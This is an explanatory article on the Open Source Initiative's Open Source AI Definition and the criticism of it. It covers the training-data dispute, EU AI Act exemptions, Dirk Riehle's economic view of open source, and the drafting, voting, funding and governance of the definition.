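# Dirk Riehle's criticism of how the Open Source Initiative defined open source AI

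## What is the Open Source AI Definition, and why did the OSI write one?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets out what the developer of an AI system must provide for the system to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit founded in 1998, released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, after a year of drafting with outside participants, followed by a board vote. In its press release, the Open Source Initiative (2024) called itself the steward of both the OSAID and the older Open Source Definition (OSD), its criteria for software licences.

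Open source AI still has no single agreed meaning, but *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes the OSI's definition as an influential reference point. The definition was contentious from the start. Several free software advocates objected that it let developers withhold their training data, and Dirk Riehle, professor for open source software at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, criticised how the OSI had drafted and approved it. Version 1.0 remains current two years later, though the OSI reported in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

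### The definition for software

Open source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. Whether a program qualifies depends largely on its licence, the legal text in which the copyright holder grants those permissions. The OSI reviews licences, not individual programs, and publishes a list of the ones it approves.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) judges licences by *The Open Source Definition* (OSD, 2006), which has ten criteria adapted from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system. A licence must let people sell the software or give it away, and distribute modified versions. It may not exclude any person, group or field of activity, so a licence that forbids business use or genetic research fails.

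Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into a form that a computer can run. Someone who has only the translated form can run the program but can hardly change it, even if the licence allows changes. The second criterion therefore requires the source code itself, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately obscured code and the output of an intermediate step do not qualify.

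### Why a trained model has no obvious source code

Large language models are made differently. Developers collect text, filter it and convert it into tokens, the short units a model processes. They then run training code, which adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the text well. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, and a programmer learns very little from reading them. To run the finished model, a user needs only the parameters and a fairly small program called the inference code.

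The materials needed to change a model depend on the change. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a modest set of new examples, requires the parameters and some standard code. Removing a source of data or correcting a filtering mistake can mean training again from the beginning, which also requires the original data and training code. The OSD's phrase about the preferred form does not settle which of these sets of materials counts. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it began the project because "nobody had a clear answer" to this question. It contrasts large models, whose training even their creators have trouble repeating, with the Linux kernel, which people wrote, can read and can reliably rebuild from its source.

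The OSI also had a political reason to write a definition. Companies were calling models open source while their licences limited who could use them and for what, and legislators were writing special provisions for open source into AI laws without a settled meaning for the term. Stefano Maffulli and Jordan Maris, the OSI's executive director and its EU policy analyst, made this case at two conferences in Amsterdam. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) acknowledges that regulatory needs, above all in the European Union, had a significant influence on the definition. The OSI also argued, on its page about the drafting process, that AI could not wait decades for a definition, as software had.

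### What version 1.0 requires

The text starts from four freedoms, which the Open Source Initiative took from the Free Software Definition. The terms of an open source AI system must allow anyone to:

- use it for any purpose, without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it, modified or not, for any purpose.

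Exercising these freedoms requires access to the preferred form for modification, which the OSI defines for machine learning as data information, code and parameters.

The controversy arose over the data information component, which requires a developer to give "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system", enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". At a minimum, the developer must describe all the training data, including any that nobody may share. The description must cover where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, how it was obtained and selected, and how it was labelled, processed and filtered. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

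The OSI does not define "substantially equivalent" in the document, so how close a rebuilt system must come to the original is a matter of judgement. The clause requires descriptions and lists but does not oblige a developer to release data. The OSI has described the rule more strictly elsewhere. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* states that data which anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared", and its *How we passed the AI conundrums* lists all legally available data among the things a developer must provide. On the wording of version 1.0, however, a developer who owned a shareable dataset and had never published it would have to publish a full description of it but not the dataset itself.

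The requirements for the other two components, code and parameters, are simpler. The developer must release the complete code for training and running the system under an OSI-approved licence, and the code must show in full how the developer processed and filtered the data. The parameters must come under "OSI-approved terms". The OSI avoided the word "licence" because it is unclear whether copyright applies to parameters. The same requirements apply to parts of a system, so a developer cannot avoid them by advertising "open source weights" instead of an open source system.

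### A model that fails

Suppose a company publishes a language model's parameters under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets people do almost anything with a work as long as they keep the notices. The company also publishes the inference code, but not the training code or any description of the data.

Anyone may use this model commercially, fine-tune it and pass it on. The licence is on the OSI's approved list, and the parameters meet their requirement. The code does not, because the company released what a user needs to run the model but not the code that shows how it filtered its text or trained on it. The company also released no data information, so a user who suspected that the model was trained on a faulty medical dataset could not check, and could not train a version without it. The model is therefore not open source AI under version 1.0 of the definition, however liberal its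 licence. It is an open model, or an "open weights" model, to use the OSI's preferred term for such releases.

Such releases are common. In *Open source AI is a lie, but it doesn't have to be*, the LessWrong writer jacobhaimes says the French company Mistral licensed weights under Apache 2.0 without releasing everything else that went into its models. When volunteers tested real systems against the draft definition, Mistral's Mixtral, Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok failed, while Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licence terms. The OSI describes these results as a learning exercise, not as certification.

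Our imaginary company could fix its release by publishing the training code and a thorough description of the data, but it would not have to publish the data itself.

### The dispute over training data

The OSI's main reason for this concession is legal. Laws that permit training on data often do not permit sharing copies of it. EU copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining that cover training on protected works but not redistribution, and patients may agree to the use of their records in a medical model without agreeing to publication. Copyright also varies by country, so a dataset that is lawful to share in one place may not be in another. The OSI argues that requiring the release of every dataset would reduce open source AI to a niche, because freely shareable data is a tiny fraction of what a powerful system needs. It compares the situation to that of Emacs, a text editor that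 counted as open source even on Solaris, an operating system with proprietary libraries that nobody could redistribute. The comparison is limited because a programmer can rewrite any line of Emacs without the source of those libraries, whereas the withheld data has shaped the parameters that a user of the model wants to change.

Critics reply that data is part of the source. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that for a neural network, "the training data is the source code". Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, warned on Debian's mailing list (2024) that a rule about data information lets developers hide their original datasets. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, wants people to be able to retrain a model from scratch, not just train it further. Bradley Kühn (2024), in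 *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that the public cannot reproduce the process that created such a system. But he admitted that he did not know whether fully public, freely licensed training data was the only acceptable answer, and he expected that finding an acceptable answer would take at least a decade. He proposed calling the document "recommendations" until then.

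How much the training data matters depends largely on who wants to modify the system. The OSI relied on volunteer groups of practitioners, who judged the training and data-processing code more important for changing a system than the data itself. That is plausible for a developer who mostly fine-tunes, but much less so for someone who wants to audit a model or remove something from it. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Open Future accepts the OSI's choice as a pragmatic, weaker standard that more systems can meet. But it considers training data the closest equivalent to a model's source and would have reserved the term "open source" for systems that include it. Such systems do exist; by 2025 the OSI itself was citing OLMo as a project with models trained entirely on open datasets. Soofi S, a German and English model, comes close. According to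 *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of its training mixture, all but a commercially licensed corpus. The paper counts the model as satisfying version 1.0 of the OSI's definition, but it would fail stricter European proposals that every token be redistributable. Debian has not settled the question either. Zhou's proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), to treat models without their original training data as incompatible with the project's guidelines, had eight seconders. Zhou withdrew it in May 2025, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), a message to Debian's mailing list, that the community was not ready to vote.

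### What depends on the label

Companies benefit from calling a product "open source" because users expect such products to leave them free from the company's control. Critics call it openwashing when a company uses the term without granting the freedoms it implies. In the European Union, the term can also reduce a company's legal obligations, and the OSI has cited this to explain why lawmakers need a clear definition.

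The EU's AI Act gives open source models only limited relief. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, have four main duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open source licence is exempt from the first two. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that such a provider, if based outside the EU, need not appoint a representative there. Open source providers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, an open source release does not necessarily reveal much about the data. Models that pose "systemic risk",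 which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, get no exemption. The Act also has a separate exception for open source AI systems, as opposed to models, which the law firm Orrick judged in *The EU AI Act* (2024) to have little practical effect.

The EU uses its own test rather than the OSI's to decide who qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission (2025) requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it bans commercial use or requires a further licence once a service passes a certain number of users. The OSI agrees on these points, but it insists on use for any purpose, whereas the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. The Commission also denies the exemption to a provider that offers the model only on its own paid platform.

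The OSI's definition and the exemption differ most on training. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, but need not publish the training code or anything like data information. So the imaginary company with its Apache licence could fail the OSI's definition and still claim the exemption if it described the model's architecture, explained how to use it and charged nothing for access, and if the model posed no systemic risk. A model that posed such a risk would lose the exemption even if it met every requirement of version 1.0.

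The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* does not bind courts or companies, but it states that it will guide enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that relies on the exemption therefore has good reason to read the Commission's conditions closely, but the law does not require it to meet the OSI's conditions.

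## What does Riehle criticise, and from what standpoint?

Dirk Riehle studied open source in industry before he became a professor, and much of his writing is about how companies make money from it. A search of his blog's listings found no post on how the OSI drafted and approved the AI definition, so his specific objections are missing here and his standpoint can only be inferred from his other writing. There he discusses the OSI's older definition for software, the word "openwashing" and, briefly, AI models.

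### An economic view of open source

Riehle led the open source research group at SAP Labs in Palo Alto, California, until he moved into academia in 2009, according to his speaker biography in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Open Source in Products*. In 2019 he wrote the first article in a bimonthly column on open source in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering association IEEE. He edits the column, which has now reached its 44th article, and writes some of the articles himself, on subjects such as licence obligations. Outside authors write the others, such as Koch's *The Prisoner's Dilemma of Open-Source Software Security* (2024), on whether governments can trust open source.

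Riehle wrote in a post titled *Time to Curb Your Open Source Wording* that he views open source "mostly from an economic perspective." He writes most often about commercial open source, in which one company owns a program, gives it away under an open source licence and sells something related, often a commercial licence to the same code. Giving the program away is a cheap way to get potential customers using it, and the company then tries to turn some of these users into paying customers.

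Many of these companies later drop the open source licence, and angry users call this a "rug pull". In *Stop maligning commercial open source, start helping it*, Riehle defends the companies, arguing that Redis, MongoDB, HashiCorp and others had already turned a great deal of venture capital into good open source software. In an earlier post he even proposed celebrating such licence changes because, he argued, commercial firms search for useful kinds of open source software that are otherwise hard to find, and society benefits from the search even if the firm eventually leaves open source.

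The Redis case gives this argument some support. In March 2024 the company removed the open source licence from its widely used database. Eight days later, as Riehle noted at the time, the Linux Foundation announced that it would host a fork, an independent continuation of the last open source version. The public therefore kept the software that investors had paid for up to that point. Redis returned to an open source licence in April 2025. But the economic argument depends heavily on how much of this software would have existed without venture capital, and one case cannot show that.

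Riehle also has a practical interest in which licences the OSI approves. Large cloud providers can sell a company's open source program as a service, competing with the company that wrote it. A copyleft licence, which requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms, can discourage this if it also covers online services. In *A plea for an open source cloud copyleft license*, Riehle reports that he asked on an OSI mailing list whether the AGPL, the best-known licence of this type, was strong enough. He concluded that it probably was not. He feared that without an effective licence, venture capital might stop funding open source altogether.

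### What the definition of open source should cover

Ten months before the OSI released its AI definition, Riehle (2023) described the OSI's main document, the Open Source Definition (OSD), as "a significant cultural achievement" and a practical tool in *The Future of the Open Source Definition*. When someone submits a new licence, participants on the OSI's mailing lists compare it with the OSD's ten criteria, much as engineers check a product against a specification. Many organisations have tried and failed to get their own licences approved. Software released under an approved licence gains the goodwill attached to the words "open source".

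He stresses that the OSD covers only the software and its licence. It leaves open who may contribute to a project, who makes the decisions and whether the plans are public. A project's licence and its way of working can therefore vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Open development | Closed development |
|---|---|---|
| **Open source licence** | Community open source | Commercial open source |
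| **Proprietary licence** | Inner source (open collaboration inside one organisation) | Traditional closed source |

The companies in the upper right cell usually ask outside contributors to sign over the rights to their code. The companies need those rights because only the owner of a whole program can sell it under a second, commercial licence. Open source foundations use similar contracts but do not take the contributions private, as a company can and sometimes does. Commercial companies also keep their plans secret from competitors and write most of the code themselves.

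Some developers consider this fake open source and want the OSD to require open governance as well. Riehle thinks a workable rule would be hard but perhaps not impossible to write, since the Apache Software Foundation has already written down some principles for running projects. He does not expect the change, because companies pay for most open source development today and the vendors who would oppose such a rule are part of the community.

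Other people want the OSD to allow restrictions on use. The Organization for Ethical Source promotes licences that forbid uses its supporters consider wrong. Riehle gives weapons that run Linux as an example of what the OSD permits. Companies that fear competition from cloud providers publish their code under "source-available" licences, which let people use it unless they compete with the company. Some of these companies would like these licences to count as open source under the OSD.

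On this point Riehle sides firmly with the OSI. He was "very happy" that it had not wavered, and predicted that vendors would have to pry the definition from its "cold dead hands". He took the same position in 2024, when the startup GitButler described its non-compete licence as open source. Riehle wrote that earlier attempts to do this had failed and that he expected this one to fail too. He defends a company's right to abandon open source, but thinks it should then stop using the name.

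In the 2023 article, Riehle proposes a way to restore trust without changing the OSD. A foundation for commercial open source would write standards of good behaviour and certify companies that met them, and companies could lose their certificates. Buyers could then judge a vendor's behaviour separately from the licence on its code. He also expected that vendors, once they had failed to weaken the OSD, would turn to their own foundations, real or fake, to gain goodwill for their products.

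The article does not deal with AI. Riehle praised the OSI for refusing restrictions on use, and the OSI's later AI definition keeps that rule. But his reasoning gives no clear answer about training data. He treats access to source code as a consequence of the right to modify a program. People disagree about which materials that right requires for a trained model, and both supporters and opponents of the OSI's definition could start from his principle.

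His tolerance of closed development also doesn't show what he would accept from the OSI when it drafts a definition. A person could easily accept a company planning its own database product in private but object to the OSI deciding in private what a term in general use should mean.

### Two meanings of openwashing

Three days after the release of the AI definition, Riehle published *The OPEN_Source-Initiative and the hyphen*, a Halloween joke about the OSI's advice on hyphens. He suggested spellings such as "OPEN_SOURCE_SOFTWARE" for better name recognition and passed on a rumour that the OSI had once failed to register "open source" as a trademark because the term was too simple, but he did not mention AI.

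His post of 7 December 2024, *What is "openwashing" (in software)?*, relates more closely to the AI definition, because the OSI used the word "openwashing" to justify that project. Riehle (2024) describes it as a term that supporters of community open source use to shame commercial open source companies, which they accuse of exploiting goodwill that community projects built up. He answers with the OSI's own definition for software, which requires only that the licence grant the necessary rights. He therefore holds that a company that grants them is providing open source software, however tightly it controls development.

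He also says the shaming benefits enthusiasts, who get to assert their moral convictions, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which want commercial companies to keep supplying new versions for free. In the long run he thinks everybody loses, because venture capital will find other ways to finance software companies and less innovative open source software will appear. The cloud providers' interest is easy to see, but the long-term prediction is harder to assess because Riehle gives no figures on how many founders or investors the criticism has put off.

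The OSI uses "openwashing" in a different sense. In *What is Open Source AI*, a presentation on the AI definition, Maffulli (2025) listed combating openwashing and informing regulators among the OSI's objectives for 2024. He complained that companies were calling AI systems open source although their licences contained restrictions that break the accepted principles.

The people Riehle criticises would accuse a company of openwashing if it released a database under an OSI-approved licence but accepted outside code only when it got the copyright. Maffulli's complaint would not apply to that company. It would apply to a company that calls its language model open source but uses a licence that bars competitors from using the model. Riehle's defence of commercial open source does not cover this second company, because it is limited to companies that grant the full set of rights. For software,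 he rejects licences of this kind as firmly as the OSI does.

Riehle's post is a poor argument against the OSI's reason for writing an AI definition. He limited it to software, as the title indicates, and aimed it at people who want "open source" to mean more than the OSD requires, while the OSI was complaining about companies that offered less.

### Open models and open source AI

In February 2026, Riehle disputed an article in *MIT Technology Review* that had argued that Chinese companies, with government backing, were embracing an open source approach to AI. In a post titled *Europe's AI opportunity: Unbiased foundation models*, he wrote that these companies typically provide "only open models", not "full-blown open source AIs".

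The Open Source Initiative separates the two in much the same way, since its AI definition requires code and data information as well as parameters.

Riehle, the OSI and the OSI's strictest critics thus agree that downloadable parameters are not enough to make an AI system open source. The critics disagree with the OSI about systems whose developers publish the parameters and all the code but only describe the data. Riehle's remark about Chinese companies does not show which side he takes in that dispute, or that he endorses the OSI's definition or the way the OSI arrived at it.

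## Who drafted the definition, who was consulted and who paid?

The OSI took more than two years to develop its definition. Its staff and a hired consultant ran the process, and more than 50 volunteers contributed. In the final year of the process, corporate sponsors and one foundation supplied most of the OSI's income. The objections below come from people other than Riehle, some of whom took part in the drafting.

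### Research and a shortened timetable

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on the definition in July 2022 with Deep Dive: AI, a podcast and online panels in which it interviewed lawyers, AI developers and activists. A series of 18 webinars followed in September 2023. In the OSI's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024), Maffulli recalls that the staff knew little about AI at first, and that the OSI had two full-time employees and a small budget at the start of 2023.

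Early in 2023 the OSI considered copying the process used to draft GPLv3, the 2007 version of the Free Software Foundation's main licence, which went through several rounds of public comment. This would have meant drafting throughout 2024 and finishing in 2025. According to the OSI's process record, the partners it approached all worried that this was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would become a generic term and that EU regulators would write a definition without the community. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI support the definition, and that some existing systems meet it.

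The OSI later acknowledged in its lessons learned that the fast pace had at times hindered consensus, and it recommended a longer timetable with pauses for reflection in future. The European Commission now applies its own test, which the partners had feared and the deadline did not prevent.

### Co-design and the numbered drafts

In autumn 2023 the OSI hired Mer Joyce, founder of the consultancy Do Big Good, to lead the co-design of the definition. Co-design means making decisions together with the people they affect. In All Things Open's *For the good of us all*, Maffulli contrasts it with the older definitions of free and open source software, which he calls works of "lone genius".

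The public launch was that October at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. Participants in workshops there, in Monterey and in Addis Ababa drafted the wording of the four freedoms. The OSI did not ask them to make their names and affiliations public, and later called this an omission. In the OSI's *We heard you*, a forum thread from September 2024, one participant also complained that discussion in late 2023 had still run on a closed mailing list, and that after asking for documentation of roles and procedures, they had learned that transparency was not a priority. Another participant replied that the early drafts had always been open to public comment and that hardly anyone had commented.

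Some people could not travel to the workshops, so in early 2024 the OSI moved the work online. Four working groups voted on which components a developer should have to provide, and the OSI built the result into draft 0.0.6, published on 10 March. Between May and July, volunteers tested 13 systems against drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. Most volunteers could not complete their reviews because they could not find the necessary documentation. Maffulli presented draft 0.0.9 in Vienna in September, and the OSI planned to announce a release candidate, a nearly final text, in Buenos Aires later that month. The OSI's *A year of tremendous progress* counts eight drafts before version 1.0 and more than 20 online town halls.

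The OSI did not hold a workshop on training data, the most disputed subject, until 10 and 11 October 2024. Eighteen experts met in Paris to recommend how developers should design, license and govern datasets. The OSI released version 1.0 of the definition 17 days later and did not make the release conditional on the experts' white paper. The workshop may have helped later policy, but it came too late to reopen the question of whether developers must release their training data.

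### How the working groups voted

Each working group examined one system: Meta's language model Llama 2; BLOOM, from an international research project; Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI; or OpenCV, a software library for computer vision. In the Open Source Initiative's *Report on working group recommendations*, several forum participants asked why the OSI was studying Llama 2 and BLOOM, whose licences were too restrictive to qualify, when Mistral had released models under Apache 2.0. The OSI answered that licences were irrelevant at that stage because it only wanted to know which components people need. It added that it was working to a fixed release date. Its answer is reasonable for components, since a language model has much the same parts under any licence.

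The four groups had 32 named members. Six worked for large technology companies: two for Meta and one each for Google, Intel, Microsoft and Samsung. Most of the others came from universities, public bodies and nonprofits, many of them in Africa. Mo Zhou, who later brought the dispute to Debian, was in the Llama 2 group. Three of the six people in the Pythia group worked for EleutherAI, which had made the model.

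The members received a list of components such as model parameters, training code and training datasets. They could cast up to four votes for each component, one each if people need it to use, study, modify or share the system. Joyce added up the votes from all the groups and compared each component's total with the average. A component with at least twice the average counted as required, one with between one and a half times and twice the average as "likely required", and one with between the average and one and a half times the average as "maybe required". For draft 0.0.6 Joyce set the cutoff just above "maybe required" because the totals dropped sharply there, and training datasets fell below it.

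Six months later Sam Johnston, a Debian developer, recounted the votes on the Open Source Initiative's forum. The OSI had put training datasets at 20 votes, and he arrived at 28. Only the Llama 2 group had been able to vote minus one, so its members had cancelled votes cast in the other groups. An OSI representative first defended the statistics as "pretty solid" but later admitted that Johnston was right and apologised. Counting the negative votes as zeros gives these totals for training datasets:

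| Working group | Members | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pythia | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenCV | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| All groups | 32 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

The OSI says that the correction left its recommendations unchanged. Johnston's published totals support this, but by a narrow margin. They average 19.6 votes per component, which put the upper limit of "maybe required" at 29.4 votes. With two more votes, training datasets would have been "likely required", a category whose components the OSI made compulsory. The margin also depends on how the votes are grouped, because Johnston's list splits those for training, validation and testing code over four rows. Merging the rows raises the average and leaves the datasets about six votes short of "likely required".

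Those four rows together have 46 votes, which weakens one of Johnston's arguments. He objected that the OSI required this code although it had fewer votes than the datasets, but he counted only one row, which had 25. He also tried a statistical method that sorts the components into two clusters. Training datasets were in the upper cluster, but so were research papers and usage documentation, which hardly anyone wants to make compulsory.

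The miscount mattered less than the decision to add up votes across the four freedoms. The definition requires all four, so a component needed for any one of them is necessary. Almost half of the members thought training data was needed to study a system, but only one thought it was needed to share one. Adding the votes together let the low figure for sharing offset the high figure for studying. The votes do fit the OSI's claim that data matters less for modifying a model, since only six members voted that it was needed for that.

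### Could the vote settle the question?

Johnston counted 16 people, half of the membership, who voted at least once to require training data. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group, had already described the result as an even split. He wrote on the forum that he had voted for training data and lost, and he asked the OSI not to claim a consensus, "because I don't think there ever was one". He thought the OSI had made a political decision and was entitled to do so.

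The OSI agreed that there had been no consensus. It replied that co-design "was not supposed to be democratic" and that the vote had only supplied a working hypothesis that a definition might work without requiring the release of datasets if it required the code and details of the data. Volunteers later ran tests and confirmed that Pythia would meet such a rule and models like Llama 2 would not.

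This reply is fair about the vote, but it relies on a test that could not support it. The test showed which systems would pass, not whether someone who wants to study a model needs its data. The OSI also reported that the developers who released their training code had released their datasets too, so the board's condition that some existing systems must qualify did not by itself rule out a stricter definition. The OSI was cautious because Pythia's dataset faced a copyright challenge in the United States.

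Johnston wanted the OSI to use rough consensus, the method of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Under that method, a majority can override an objection only after the group has considered it and explained why other reasons outweigh it. The OSI's plan instead called for endorsements from major stakeholders before the release candidate, so critics could withhold support but not delay the text. Zacchiroli lost a second argument. Posting as zack (2024), in *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it*, he recalled pressing for separate labels or levels depending on how available the training data was. He still thought the final definition better than nothing.

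### Who took part, and who was missing

The OSI sought views from six groups: creators of AI systems, writers of licences, regulators, licensees who build on a system, end users, and "subjects", who are affected by a system without choosing to use it. It estimated that 31% of the more than 50 volunteers developed open source AI, 46% deployed it and 90% used it. Over 30% were women, transgender or nonbinary, and over 40% were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. The OSI gives the number of countries represented as "nearly 30" in one part of its record and "30+" in another.

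Joyce's team had sought out groups that such projects tend to overlook. One volunteer, Rahmat Akintola, led a programme for women in machine learning in Accra, joined the OpenCV group and later presented the draft at a large AI conference in Dakar. The OSI did reach well beyond its usual circle, as it claimed, but the percentages describe volunteers whom nobody had elected to represent anyone.

Kühn, whose objections to the data rule appear above, also asked where the painters, novelists, actors, playwrights, musicians and poets had been. He argued that programmers could define open source software alone because they wrote it, whereas models also depend on the work of people outside the field. The OSI included content creators in its category of "subjects", but it counted nearly all its volunteers as subjects because AI developers had used their data at some point, so a programmer with a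 public blog could represent the same category as a novelist. None of the 32 working group members was listed under an artists' or writers' organisation. The two endorsers that the OSI listed as subjects in October 2024, the Digital Public Goods Alliance and OpenForum Europe, work on technology policy.

The OSI's board mostly answered a different complaint, from developers who felt that it had stopped listening to them. Brockmeier (2024) reports in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* that Thierry Carrez, the board's vice chair, said the OSI's traditional constituency had been heard along with others. This may satisfy developers who felt outnumbered, but it does not address Kühn's point about artists.

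Some companies also complained to the OSI that the drafting moved too fast for their representatives to get an official position from management. Others found the process too open-ended and lost interest.

### How participants treated dissenters

Julia Ferraioli, an open source AI strategist at Amazon Web Services (AWS) who wanted the definition to require training data, announced her resignation from the OSI in a LinkedIn post about harassment and mental health. According to heise online's *AI definition*, she wrote that people had called her a liar and an enemy of open source and told her to keep quiet. She also complained of deceptive arguments and a lack of transparency. Many commenters on the post described similar experiences.

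Her account is serious, but heise online does not report who said these things or whether they worked for the OSI. In BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024), Carlo Piana, then chair of the OSI's board, called the process as a whole "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair", but he did not address her allegations. The OSI's published list of objections includes complaints about biased selection and unfair voting, but none about harassment. At the question session in Raleigh, board member Tracy Hinds said the board recognised that people were upset and felt unheard.

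The forum thread on the vote is a milder example of the problem. The OSI opened it by asking members to stop repeating arguments and to state their concerns briefly. When Johnston challenged the tally, the OSI's representative asked him to respect Joyce's work and suggested that people questioned it because they disliked the result. Johnston persisted, and he was right about the error. He accepted an apology and apologized himself for pushing so hard.

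### Who paid

The Sloan Foundation (2024), a US philanthropy, gave the OSI $249,150 to develop an AI definition "supported by a diverse set of stakeholders". This was the only grant income in the OSI's 2024 accounts. It paid for the Paris workshop and for outreach outside the United States and Europe, including Akintola's work.

Companies gave more. The OSI's accounts, which the Open Source Initiative's *2025 annual report* brings up to date, show these amounts in thousands of dollars:

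| Income | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorships | 353 | 520 | 357 |
| Grants | 0 | 249 | 50 |
| Contributions | 139 | 227 | 204 |
| Membership dues | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| Events and other | 261 | 69 | 32 |
| Total | 776 | 1,091 | 667 |
| Sponsorships as share of total | 45% | 48% | 54% |

Sponsorship income at the Open Source Initiative (OSI) rose by 47% in the year of the definition and then fell by almost a third. The OSI blames the fall on weaker sponsorship across the technology industry and on a change of executive director. It acknowledged "some churn" among its sponsors in *It's 2025, we're ready for more open source* (2025). The accounts do not break the income down by company, so they cannot show whether any sponsor left because of the definition.

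Some of the sponsorship was for the AI project itself. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Sponsor 2024* (2024) lists packages for "Defining Open Source AI" priced from $3,000 to $50,000. The most expensive included a prominent logo, 48 social media mentions, talk slots at meetings and an invitation to a panel at All Things Open. No package included a vote or a right to review the text, though a talk slot gives a company an audience.

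Several of the OSI's backers develop AI models. Google lists the OSI in its *Organizations we support*. Microsoft became a premium sponsor some years before the AI project, joining Google, Facebook, GitHub, HPE and IBM, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins the Open Source Initiative*. Kühn points out that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had the title of "Thought Leader" for Deep Dive: AI. He thinks the OSI's haste made it an easy target for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to govern it.

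### Did sponsors change the text?

Employees of companies with an interest in the result took part in the process. Justin Colannino of Microsoft belonged to the Pythia group and sat on the OSI's board. Two Meta employees voted in the Llama 2 group and later helped review Llama 2 against the draft definition. Johnston wrote that one of them had voted every time against requiring data, and another forum participant concluded that Meta had exploited the flawed vote.

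The votes do not support that conclusion. Zacchiroli wanted training data to be compulsory, but by Johnston's own count he cast 49 negative votes across all components, more than the rest of the group's 43. He was astonished to learn their effect. Removing all the negative votes also left the recommendation unchanged.

The companies did not get a definition that suited their models, since Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 both failed to meet it. A Meta spokesperson told heise online that the company disagreed with the definition, and a participant in the drafting wrote on Debian's mailing list that Meta was lobbying EU regulators to adopt its own version. Amazon's staff, by contrast, criticized the definition as too permissive. Cassel (2024) reports in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* that Tom Callaway, a strategist at AWS, said it damaged every established understanding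 of open source.

The rule on data information favours companies that want to keep their datasets private, and sponsors may have welcomed it. But EleutherAI and other nonprofits also had reason to want it, because publishing datasets had exposed them to copyright claims. Showing that money changed the text would require connecting a sponsor's request to a particular change in a draft, and none of the critics cited here has done so. For the period from February 2024 onwards, outsiders can check the published votes, drafts and forum posts. They have much less evidence about the closed mailing list and the workshops of 2023, whose participants the OSI did not name.

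## Did the OSI have the authority to define the term, and how did its board decide?

Anyone may publish a definition of open source AI, but the OSI needed some authority because it wanted companies and legislators to treat its definition as the standard. That authority could come from trademark law, the OSI's own rules or long custom.

### Trademark law

The OSI does not own a trademark on the term "open source". Bruce Perens, who wrote the OSD and co-founded the OSI, applied for one while he belonged to another nonprofit, Software in the Public Interest. He paid the fee himself and, according to Tech Monitor, later assigned the mark to his co-founder Eric Raymond, though Software in the Public Interest said it still owned the mark. The application lapsed in 1999. Raymond, then the OSI's president, announced that the mark had virtually no chance of being registered because the phrase was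 too descriptive. In his statement, reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (2007), he told supporters that "we must rely on market pressure to protect the concept from abuse".

The OSI owns trademarks in its name, its logo and the phrase "OSI Approved Open Source License". In *Open Source Property* (2020), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell pointed out that, according to the public record, the OSI owns "open source" only as part of longer marks like these. It can object if a company falsely advertises a licence as OSI-approved, but it cannot use trademark law to stop Meta from calling Llama open source. The US registration of its logo covers advocacy and education about non-proprietary software, so it doesn't help with AI models either.

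### The bylaws

Under the Open Source Initiative's *Bylaws* (2006), the OSI "shall have no members" in the legal sense, and the board exercises all of its powers. Four directors are normally a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three directors could in principle adopt a definition. Supporters who pay dues and affiliated organisations vote on candidates for eight of the twelve board seats. But the OSI's *Elections of the Board of Directors* (2014) describes these votes as advisory, and the board makes the appointments.

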